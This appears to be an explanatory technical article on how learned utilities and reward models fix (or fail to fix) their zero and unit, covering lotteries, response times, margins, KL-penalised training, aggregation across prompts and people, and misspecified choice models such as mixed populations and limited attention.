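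Whether learned utilities are too compressed or too spread out depends on the fitting method and the amount of data. If one option beats another 70% of the time, the estimated gap between their utilities is 0.85 without a penalty. With a penalty of half the sum of squared utilities, the gap is 0.69 after 10 comparisons and 0.83 after 100. If judges compared each pair of poems ten times and each pair of programs a hundred times, the same penalty would compress the poems' utilities more, and multiplying all the utilities by one number wouldn't undo this.

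### Lotteries

Lotteries can reveal spacing even if the judge never wavers. Suppose someone prefers a coin flip between w and z to a coin flip between x and y. If this person maximises expected utility, then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y), and therefore u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

We can find numerical utilities by varying the odds in a lottery. If we set A's utility to 0 and E's to 1, then D's utility is 0.75 for a judge who is indifferent between D for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of E and a 25% chance of A. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency conditions, they determine utilities up to a positive affine transformation. This again holds within a chosen format, here expected utility.

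The extra assumption is that attitudes to risk and the value of the outcomes are the same thing. Someone who is indifferent between $400 for certain and a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing might get less from each further dollar, or might just dislike gambling. Baccelli and Mongin argue that the theorem's conditions concern only choices under risk, so they give no reason to prefer the first explanation to the second. The test is also hard to run, because the judge has to regard the coin flip as even. Baccelli and Mongin describe a 1957 experiment in which people seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails, so the experimenters eventually used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces.

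Lotteries also help with Debreu's richness requirement, because mixing two outcomes in different proportions gives a continuous range of options. Ryan describes a 2008 theorem by John Dagsvik that combines the two approaches. Its main additional condition is that if a beats b at least as often as c beats d, this remains true after mixing each of the four with the same lottery in the same proportion. The win rate then rises with the difference in expected utility. Ryan shows that a weaker consistency condition can replace the quadruple condition in this setting. But he also acknowledges that people rarely pick an option that is plainly worse in every respect, even when the difference in utility is small, which is evidence against the whole family of models.

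### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decision-making in psychology, makes this precise. Evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate v, the utility difference between the two options, with random fluctuations on top. The person chooses the first option when the evidence reaches a threshold b, and the second when it reaches −b. The chance of choosing the first option is

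1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a temperature of 1/(2b), so cautious people, who have high thresholds, make less noisy choices. From choices alone, we can estimate only the product bv. Response times provide a second equation. If we score each choice as +1 or −1, the average score divided by the average response time equals v/b. We can then solve for b and v using bv and v/b.

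For example, suppose two people each choose the first option 73.1% of the time, so that bv is 0.5 for both. If the first person takes 0.92 seconds on average to decide, v is 0.5 and b is 1. If the second takes 0.23 seconds, v is 1 and b is 0.5. They choose each option equally often, but the second person has twice the utility difference and half the caution.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate an unknown threshold from the fastest responses. Their method works for anonymous judges who make one choice each and whose utilities differ, but all the judges must share the same threshold, which amounts to assuming a shared temperature. In tests on synthetic data and on real choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, it did as well as a version that was given the threshold. *In-Context Reward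 Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) fixes the thresholds at ½ and −½ instead of estimating them, which sets the Bradley-Terry temperature to 1.

Even with response times, one scale is arbitrary. Multiplying the drift, the threshold and the random fluctuations by the same number would change neither the choices nor the times, so the size of the fluctuations is set to 1 by convention. Response times therefore separate preference from caution, but only in units of these fluctuations, which are a different kind of noise. The recorded time must also be decision time. Someone who takes ten seconds to read a long answer isn't necessarily undecided, so the basic model has to be adjusted for reading time.

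A more cautious approach uses only the order of the times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons by speed within a group, such as all those by one annotator, and trains a model to give faster choices larger utility differences. This requires only that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within each group, not a formula linking speed to strength of preference. Like the ranking of win rates in Debreu's theorem, a ranking of utility differences can fix utilities up to a positive affine transformation if there are enough suitable comparisons. In simulations, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit using 61% to 83% as much data, judged partly by how well the learned distances between utilities correlated with the true ones.

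### Thresholds, margins and weights

The most direct way to get a unit is to ask a question that already contains one. Fang and colleagues do this with anchor labels. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, for whether its utility is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a high threshold τ₂. If the utility follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, the two "yes" rates give the number of standard deviations by which r exceeds each threshold. Call these z₁ and z₂. Then

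s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 10 points, and an answer passes the first 84.1% of the time and the second 30.9% of the time. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −0.5, so s and r are both 6.7 points. Two thresholds fix both the zero and the unit of the scale. One threshold would fix only the zero, because moving r away from the threshold and increasing s in proportion would leave the "yes" rate unchanged.

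This works only if the thresholds mean the same thing for every answer and the labels reflect the same utility, with the same noise, as the choices. Fang and colleagues had no existing datasets with such labels from people, so they made the labels by scoring answers with another reward model or a language-model judge and cutting the scores at two quantiles. The resulting unit is therefore that of the scoring model. Zhao and colleagues used paintings with agreed ratings as fixed points, which have a clearer meaning because people had rated the paintings on the five-point scale itself.

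A known margin in the comparison can instead fix the unit. Suppose judges say whether D is better than C, and separately whether it is better by at least 5 points. If the true gap is 10 points and the temperature is 10 points, the "yes" rates are 73.1% and 62.2%, which correspond to 1 and 0.5 temperatures. The difference of half a temperature comes from the 5-point margin, so the temperature is 10 points.

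Khorasani and colleagues prove that a set of margins fixes the scale exactly when no list of numbers, one for each answer, reproduces all the margins as differences. Suppose the margins are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 4 for A over C. Assigning 4, 2 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces them, so the scale remains free. If the last margin is 3 instead, no such numbers exist, and the scale is fixed. A single comparison between two answers cannot fix the scale, but two comparisons of the same pair with different margins can, as with D and C.

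The theorem also assumes that margins are given in units of reward, but annotators usually supply labels such as "slightly better". Treating those labels as 1, 2 and 3 units assumes that they are evenly spaced. Khorasani and colleagues had only one pair of answers for most training prompts, so they estimated the noise scales with one network shared across prompts, and set the geometric mean of the scales to 1. This lets them compare noise between prompts, but the overall unit is again a convention.

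Constraints on weights also set the unit by convention. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) model a user's utility as a weighted sum of known reward scores, with weights that cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Choices determine each weight divided by the temperature. If these ratios are 3 and 1, they sum to 4, so the temperature is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Choices therefore determine the ratio between the weights, which is informative about the user if the scores cover what the user cares about. The temperature, however, depends on the constraint. If the largest weight had to equal 1 instead, the weights would be 1 and 0.33, the temperature would be 0.33, and the model would predict the same choices.

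## Which conclusions survive a change of zero and unit?

The missing zero and unit matter only for some purposes. Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question being asked (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). For an interval scale, the test is whether a statement stays true after every positive affine transformation.

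The table applies the test to the five options. The points scale is the original, from 0 to 40. Subtracting 20 from each value and dividing by the temperature, 10, gives the centred scale, with values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Statement | In points | Centred, in temperatures | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E is the best option | 40 is the highest | 2 is the highest | Yes |
| C for certain beats a coin flip between A and D | 20 against 15 | 0 against −0.5 | Yes |
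| The gap from B to E is three times the gap from A to B | 30 against 10 | 3 against 1 | Yes |
| D is three times as good as B | 30 against 10 | 1 against −1 | No |
| B is worse than nothing | 10, so false | −1, so true | No |
| B and D together are worth as much as E | 40 against 40 | 0 against 2 | No |

Taking a difference removes the constant, and dividing one difference by another removes the multiplier as well. The last statement fails because it compares two options with one, so the constant is added twice on one side and once on the other. Comparing B and D with A and E would be fine.

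"Worse than nothing" becomes meaningful if doing nothing is itself an option on the list, because the statement then compares two options.

### Lotteries

The expected utility of a lottery is an average weighted by probabilities that sum to 1. Multiplying every outcome's utility by a positive number a and adding b therefore turns each lottery's expected utility U into aU + b, so the ranking of the lotteries stays the same.

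Von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result is the converse: no other change of the utilities preserves the ranking of all lotteries. To see why, return to the judge who is indifferent between D for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of E and a 25% chance of A. Any utility function v whose expected value ranks this judge's lotteries correctly must satisfy

v(D) = 0.75 · v(E) + 0.25 · v(A) = v(A) + 0.75 · (v(E) − v(A)).

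The 0.75 comes from the judge's preferences, so it is the same for every such function. B and C have their own probabilities. Once we pick numbers for A and E, which is the same as picking a zero and a unit, all the others follow.

Squaring the five utilities, for example, gives 0, 100, 400, 900 and 1,600. The order is unchanged, but the coin flip between A and D is now worth 450, more than C at 400. So a utility with only the order right can be used to pick the best option but can still rank gambles wrongly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best policy (rule for choosing actions) in the environment the data came from. Noise-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order, which is not enough when actions have random results.

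### Training with a penalty

Reinforcement learning on a language model often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the standard formula for the best policy, which here means the best set of probabilities for the model's answers:

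π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z(x):

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β).

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the best policy, but multiplying them does. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards are one unit apart, and β is 1. The best policy then gives the better answer 73% of the time. Tripling the rewards leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged but raises that figure to 95%, exactly as dividing β by three would.

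Researchers can adjust β to compensate for a multiplier that is the same for all prompts. Multipliers that differ between prompts are a bigger problem, and learned utilities can easily have them. Suppose the judges of poems have a temperature of 10 points and the judges of programs have a temperature of 5. A true gap of 10 points then becomes a learned gap of 1 between two poems and 2 between two programs. If the two answers to each prompt start out equally likely and β is 1, training gives the better poem a probability of 73% and the better program 88%, only because the judges of programs were more consistent.

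Sometimes a separate multiplier for each prompt is useful. Matrenok and colleagues study tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong and the goal is to get at least one right answer in k attempts. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary training with each prompt's reward multiplied by

k · (1 − p)^(k − 1),

where p is the best policy's chance of success on that prompt. With four attempts, the multiplier is 2.9 for a prompt with a 10% success rate and 0.004 for one with a 90% success rate. Rescaling the rewards prompt by prompt therefore amounts to choosing a different goal.

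### Adding up over prompts

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving it on one can make it worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO, a method that learns from choices without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

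To judge such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum value a model by its expected reward on each prompt, summed over prompts. They prove that two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all possible models the same way exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a greater than 0.

Each prompt can have its own constant added to its rewards, but all prompts must share one multiplier. In one example, model A avoids a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. Model A is better by 99.6 in total. If we divide the medical prompt's rewards by 1,000, every choice between two answers to the same prompt stays the same, but the medical improvement is worth only 0.1 and model B comes out ahead by 0.3.

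Win-or-lose labels can't always identify the best model. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their labels would be identical, so any method that uses only the labels would pick the same model for both, and would be wrong for one of them. Noisy choices give some information about how much better one answer is than another, but these differences can be compared across prompts only if the noise has the same scale on every prompt.

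Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common unit. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. In one test, annotators also stated their overall preference between two hypothetical models that differed on just three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is fairly direct evidence that the amounts carry useful information about trade-offs, though nobody had to pay.

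They also found that, on held-out pairs, reward differences learned from the amounts had a mean squared error 56% lower than those learned from choices. But the error was measured against the amounts themselves, and reward differences learned from choices need not be in units of money, so part of the gap may be due to a difference in units.

### Adding up over people

Changing one person's unit of utility can change which plan has the higher total utility. Suppose one person's utility is 1 higher for plan X than for plan Y, and another's is 1.5 lower. Y's total is then 0.5 higher. Doubling the first person's utilities and temperature leaves that person's choices unchanged, but X's total is now 0.5 higher. The same can happen when adding the outputs of two reward models. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves each person with a separate unit.

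A common remedy is to give everyone's utilities the same spread, but different ways of doing this can give different results. The next table shows Ann's and Bob's utilities for four plans, with two totals for each plan. One total adds their utilities after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1, and the other adds them after dividing each person's by that person's standard deviation.

| Plan | Ann | Bob | Total, each from 0 to 1 | Total, each divided by its standard deviation |
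|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| Y | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.00 |

Y wins by one method and X by the other. Both also assume that Ann and Bob care equally strongly overall, which we can't infer from their choices.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, citing their theorem that multiplying the rewards by a constant makes no difference. But the theorem covers a single multiplier for the whole reward function, not a separate one for each annotator. Dividing this way is reasonable if annotators differ only in how freely they name large sums, but if some see more at stake, it discards that information.

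### Rewards added up over time

Adding a constant to the reward at every step of a game or robotics task does not change which behaviour is best if all attempts have the same length, but it can if some attempts end early.

Suppose a program is in a maze with an exit that is worth 10 and takes 20 steps to reach. The program can also fall into a pit after one step, which ends the game, or wander until the game stops after 100 steps. Both of these outcomes are worth nothing.

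| Constant per step | Exit (20 steps) | Pit (1 step) | Wander (100 steps) | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Leave by the exit |
| +1 | 30 | 1 | 100 | Wander |
| −1 | −10 | −1 | −100 | Jump into the pit |

All three versions of the reward would fit comparisons between clips of equal length equally well. Normalising the learned reward to a mean of zero, as the early work on Atari games and simulated robots did, also picks a constant, which may not be suitable.

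Skalse and colleagues' analysis explains when the constant matters. They use a known family of harmless changes called potential shaping, which adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The function Φ can take any value in each state, and γ is the discount rate, the factor by which each further step of delay reduces the value of a reward. When these terms are summed over an attempt, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so the total changes only by −Φ of the starting state. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between lotteries over whole attempts determine the reward up to three changes: a positive multiplier, potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and arbitrary rewards for moves that can never happen.

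Adding c to every step is potential shaping with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, but Φ must be zero in states where the game has ended. Correct shaping would therefore add c/(1 − γ) to the final step instead of c, to make up for the later steps that never take place. With c at 1 and γ at 0.99, it would add 100 to the final step. Adding only 1 penalizes ending the game in a way the original reward did not.

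The same freedom appears when a language model's reasoning is scored step by step. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that, with a penalty for leaving the reference model, the best policy determines the reward only up to an added term: a function of the text so far, minus the discounted expected value of that function at the next step. For a single complete answer, this term reduces to the familiar constant for each prompt. Adding a constant to the reward for every word, however, would encourage longer or shorter answers.

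Comparing clips of different lengths can supply the missing zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the temperature is known, unlimited noisy comparisons between clips of any length determine the reward for every possible step exactly. The clips may be empty, and comparing a one-step clip with an empty one measures that step's reward against zero.

### Accepting and refusing

A rule such as "keep every answer that scores above 1.5" requires scores with a fixed zero and a fixed unit. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 3 and 2, and two answers to another prompt score 1 and 0. The rule keeps both answers to the first prompt. If we subtract 2 from the first prompt's scores and add 2 to the second's, the rule keeps both answers to the second prompt instead, even though these shifts don't change the predicted choices.

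*PerSPL* (2026) addresses this problem in reward models for individual users, which can have a free constant for every combination of prompt and user. The method also learns from single answers that have not been compared with others, so it must interpret their scores relative to those of answers to other prompts. The usual accuracy test, on pairs of answers to the same prompt, can't detect wrong constants. *PerSPL* therefore also tests whether preferred answers score above rejected answers to different prompts.

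A threshold chosen on one dataset can also fail on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each of six reward models that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2, a related dataset. Better answers in HelpSteer2 might partly explain the increase. With a separate threshold designed to limit the share of unhelpful answers, that share stayed within five percentage points for four of the six models. Keeping the top 30% of each dataset requires no fixed threshold, but the constants for individual prompts still affect which answers are kept.

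When a model must decide whether to answer or refuse, one solution is to treat the refusal as another answer to the same prompt. The model then answers if its best answer scores higher than "I don't know". The prompt's constant cancels because both scores include it.

Other decisions need scores that are comparable between prompts. Choices within prompts leave each prompt's constant free, so some outside link is necessary. The two thresholds of Fang and colleagues would supply a common zero and unit if they meant the same thing on every prompt. Their proof shows that two such anchors are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. Comparisons between answers to different prompts could also link the prompts. The margins studied by Khorasani and colleagues can fix each prompt's unit but leave its constant free, which is enough to rank models by total reward but not to apply a threshold.

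### Spread and the speed of learning

The spread of the rewards also affects how fast a model learns from them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the answers a model currently gives to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

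(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely than low-scoring ones and gets little signal when all the likely answers score about the same.

Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², so raw variances depend on the arbitrary unit. Razin and colleagues therefore put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The rescaled models still differ in which answers they score far apart. A reward model may separate excellent answers from terrible ones and still give nearly equal scores to the answers the language model actually produces.

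In the main experiment, a large reward model called ArmoRM supplied the true utilities. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model separately on five learned rewards, on the true reward, and on a version of the true reward with the same order but smaller gaps. This version ranked every pair correctly, but its variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the learned rewards. Training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training data), training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward itself, whose variance was 0.256.

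After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the model's own answers. These figures cover only six rewards, the five learned ones and the version of the true reward with smaller gaps. The researchers built that version to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. The advantage of a high-variance reward can also be temporary, because with longer training the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

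High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the true reward. Variance depends on the language model being trained, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

None of this applies if the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished answers. A model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best one, however small the gaps between its scores.

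## When is the mismatch more than a shift and a scale?

With unlimited data, centring and rescaling turn the learned utilities into the true ones, but only if the choice model is right. When it is wrong, there may be no shift and multiplier that do this.

### What the fit returns when the model is wrong

Take a pair in which one option wins a share p of the choices, and suppose the fitted utilities predict a share q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

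p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood utilities minimize its average, with each pair weighted by how often the judges compared it. These utilities match every win rate if any list of utilities can. Otherwise they are a compromise, influenced most by the pairs compared most often.

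In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), A beats B 59.9% of the time, a lead of 0.4 temperatures, and B beats C 88.1% of the time, a lead of 2.0. Under Bradley-Terry, A should then lead C by 2.4 and win 91.7% of their comparisons, but it wins only 59.9%.

| | Observed | Fitted, all pairs equally common | Fitted, A–B three times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 59.9% | 46.9% | 54.6% |
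| A beats C | 59.9% | 72.8% | 75.7% |
| B beats C | 88.1% | 75.2% | 72.2% |
| Utilities of A, B, C | | 0.98, 1.11, 0 | 1.14, 0.96, 0 |

A wins both of its match-ups, but the first fit ranks B first. Showing judges the A–B pair more often moves A to first place, even though nobody's choices have changed. More data of the same kind would not correct the first ranking, because both fits already assume unlimited data.

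Checking that the fit has stabilized does not help either. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley-Terry win rates so that no list of utilities could match them, while keeping the closest list the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned utilities came about equally close to that list whether or not the rates had been altered. But the predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the altered rates and 2.8 points with the originals.

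### Mixed populations

Suppose 60% of the judges prefer A to B by 3 units and the other 40% prefer B to A by 10 units, with a temperature of 1 unit for everyone. The average utility of A minus that of B is

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2,

so B is better on average. The first group chooses A 95.3% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 57.2% of all choices. The fitted difference is ln(0.572/0.428), or +0.29 in favour of A.

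A positive slope can't fix this, because 0.29 multiplied by a positive number is still positive, and an added constant cancels out of the difference. A negative slope would correct this pair but reverse the order of every pair on which the two groups agree.

The error arises because choice rates level off. Someone who prefers B by 10 units already chooses it almost every time. If the 40% preferred B by 100 units instead, the average difference would be −38.2, but the fitted difference would still be +0.29.

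In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) treat each person's utility as a weighted sum of an option's features. They show that if the feature differences between paired options follow a normal distribution, the fit recovers, up to scale, an average of people's feature weights in which each person counts in proportion to their average p(1 − p), the variance of a choice made with probability p. People who are surer of their choices therefore have less influence. In the A–B comparison, p(1 − p) is about 0.045 for someone in the majority and 0.00005 for someone in the minority, a ratio of about a thousand to one. Each person's influence depends on an average over many pairs, so someone who is certain about one pair may still have influence through others.

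### The link to Borda count

An option's Borda count is the average rate at which it beats the other options. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count if all pairs are equally common. The fit matches each option's predicted number of wins to its actual number, so an option that wins more often against the same opponents must have a higher fitted utility.

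Borda count and average utility treat strong preferences differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking, then averages the percentiles across people. They illustrate this with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for an option equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the people have a utility of twice the number and the other half have zero. The average utility equals the number throughout, so option 1 has the highest average utility. But its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as option 0.45's.

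The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, except for some unusual distributions. They can disagree even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A wins both of its comparisons but comes second.

If some options appear more often than others, the average win rate has to be weighted accordingly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider two equally large groups and three answers:

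| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Y is the best on average and narrowly beats X, but X beats Z more often than Y does (57% against 52%). If X and Y are shown equally often, the fit ranks Y first when Z makes up 2% of the answers shown, and X first when Z makes up 4%. If all three are equally common, the fit ranks X first at a temperature of 1 and Y first at a temperature of 2. With one population, raising the temperature would only shrink the scale.

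Shirali and colleagues found similar effects in a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. The four answers ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Borda count ranked the third answer highest, though it was only the second or third choice of each political group, while average utility ranked "not at all likely" highest. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative also changed the Borda winner. The utilities here are estimates that depend on an assumed choice model, so this is better evidence that the two rules disagree on realistic data than that either rule is right.

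### Can a different method recover the average?

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average utilities from anonymous choices. Suppose everyone picks their favourite, and 60% of people prefer A by 3 units. A then wins 60% of the choices, however strongly the other 40% prefer B. If they prefer B by 2 units, A is better on average by 1.0, but if they prefer B by 10 units, B is better by 2.2.

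Progress therefore requires an assumption or more information. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues assumes that people's departures from the average utility are symmetric, meaning that a departure in one direction is as likely as an equal one in the other. The majority then always favours the option with the higher average utility, so the method chooses the utilities that correctly predict the most choices. The usual loss function also penalises errors in the win rates, which the mixture distorts.

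They tested this on 200 simulated people. Each was a language model given a real person's survey answers, and it supplied probabilities of preferring one answer over another for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a utility function to each simulated person's probabilities and treated the average of these functions as the true utility. They measured error as the angle between the learned and true feature weights, where zero means they point in the same direction. The sign estimator reduced the angle from 63° to 41° and disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of pairs.

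The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some violations. It would still choose A in the case with 60% and 40%, since A wins most choices there. It recovers the direction of the weights but not their size. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a typical well-specified fit.

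Shirali and colleagues instead use information about the annotators. They show that knowing which two choices came from the same person is enough to correct DPO approximately, but not to recover the average exactly.

### Limited attention and cycles

Judges can also differ from one pair to the next in how much they notice. In Xing's model,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = η + β · (u(A) − u(B)),

where P is the chance that A wins, β measures how much attention the relevant difference gets, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the answer on the left. Each pair has its own β and η. If β is the same for all pairs and η is zero, limited attention only rescales the utilities.

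The three options in the first table have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and η is zero. β is 2 for B against C, 0.4 for A against B and 0.2 for A against C. This could happen if B and C are short answers that are easy to compare, while A is a long technical answer whose merits take effort to check. A loses first place because judges miss much of what makes it better.

An even split between two answers could therefore mean that they are equally good or that the judges missed a large difference. Xing proves that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone. Judges who pay less attention must also make more comparisons to establish even which answer is better. When β is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number needed.

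However, varying attention can usually be detected from the win rates. The log odds of a comparison are ln(P / (1 − P)). In the example, the log odds from A to B, B to C and C back to A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0. Under Bradley-Terry, log odds are differences in utility, so they would add up to zero around any closed loop. Xing proves that a list of utilities can match all the win rates exactly if and only if the log odds around every loop add up to zero.

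The most extreme failure is a cycle of majorities, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. No ranking agrees with all three majorities. This can happen even if every person is perfectly consistent. If a third of people rank A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, each majority is 67%. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same utility and predicts an even split for every pair.

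Xing looked for such patterns in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops that no list of utilities can represent accounted for 4.2% of the (weighted, squared) log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Xing doesn't attribute this excess to attention, since pooling voters and prompts can also create loops. The excess is real but small, so for this dataset a single list of utilities is a good summary of the pooled votes, though it isn't necessarily a good estimate of average utility.

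### When the order survives but the spacing doesn't

The link function is the curve that turns utility differences into win rates. If the true link function is not logistic but is the same for every pair, and all pairs are equally common, the learned utilities still have the right order, but their spacing can be wrong. The order is preserved because the better of two options beats every third option more often, so it has the higher Borda count.

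Suppose win rates follow the Cauchy curve, arctan(d)/π + ½, where d is the utility difference. This curve approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic. The table shows a reference option with utility zero and four better options, each compared only with the reference. The last column gives the error left after fitting the best straight line from learned to true utilities.

| True utility | Win rate against reference | Learned utility | Remaining error (true minus fitted) |
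|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 1.10 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 1.75 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 92.2% | 2.47 | −0.8 |
| 8 | 96.0% | 3.19 | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the true utility adds only about 0.7 to the learned utility, so the best option looks much less exceptional than it is.

One remedy is to learn the curve along with the utilities. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) first fits utilities with the logistic curve, then replaces it with the non-decreasing curve that best matches the observed win rates, and can repeat both steps. In simulations with a true Cauchy curve, this improved predictions for unseen pairs in many cases, though too many repetitions led to overfitting. It also improved predictions of football, baseball and tennis results. Some of these gains appeared only when training data were scarce, and Yamasaki attributes similar gains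 in the simulations to overfitting by the ordinary model, not to a wrong curve. The learned curve can have flat stretches, where different utilities predict the same win rate, so Yamasaki recommends ranking by Borda count.

The logistic curve doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits* (2026) found in experiments that a method that assumed a logistic curve made better decisions than one that assumed no curve, as long as the true curve was close to logistic. When the true curve was further from logistic, the advantage shrank and could reverse. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) varied the curve while keeping the rewards fixed, and one of the methods that learn the curve did best throughout. If only the direction of a difference matters, a wrong curve may do little harm. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports that one method trained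 with the wrong curve still learned useful behaviour because the signs of its estimated differences were right, though their sizes were unreliable and made training less stable.

The way researchers build pairs can bend the scale too. A common procedure generates N answers to a prompt, has a judge pick the best, and pairs it with a worse one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse a simplified version in which the losing answer is an independent random draw. An answer wins its batch only if the other N − 1 are all worse. If F is the share of the model's answers that are no better than this one, and each single answer is rare, the learned utility is approximately

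(N − 1) · ln F + constant.

True utilities affect the learned utilities only through the ranking of the answers. With N at 4, the median answer's learned utility is 2.08 above that of the answer at the 25th percentile, but the best answer's is only 0.86 above that of the answer at the 75th, whatever the true gaps are. Changing N only rescales these gaps. Changing the model that writes the answers changes their relative sizes, because the learned gap between two answers grows when more of the model's output falls between them. In practice the loser usually comes from the same batch as the winner, and then the learned utilities come close to a formula of this kind only when N is large.

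### Finding the cause

Loop sums can be computed from the choices alone. One can tell whether a sum is too large to be noise by comparing it with its standard error, or by simulating choices from the fitted model many times, as Xing did. With 100 comparisons per pair, the sum of 2.0 in the first example is nearly five standard errors from zero. Mixed populations can be harder to detect. For X, Y and Z the sum is only 0.23 in size, and it would take about 900 comparisons per pair for this to be twice the standard error. The test also requires loops, and there are none if each answer appears in only one comparison.

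The test does not detect every failure. If judges like concise answers more than they should, and this adds a fixed bonus to each concise answer, every loop still sums to zero. The learned utilities then match the choices perfectly but do not reflect the answers' true quality.

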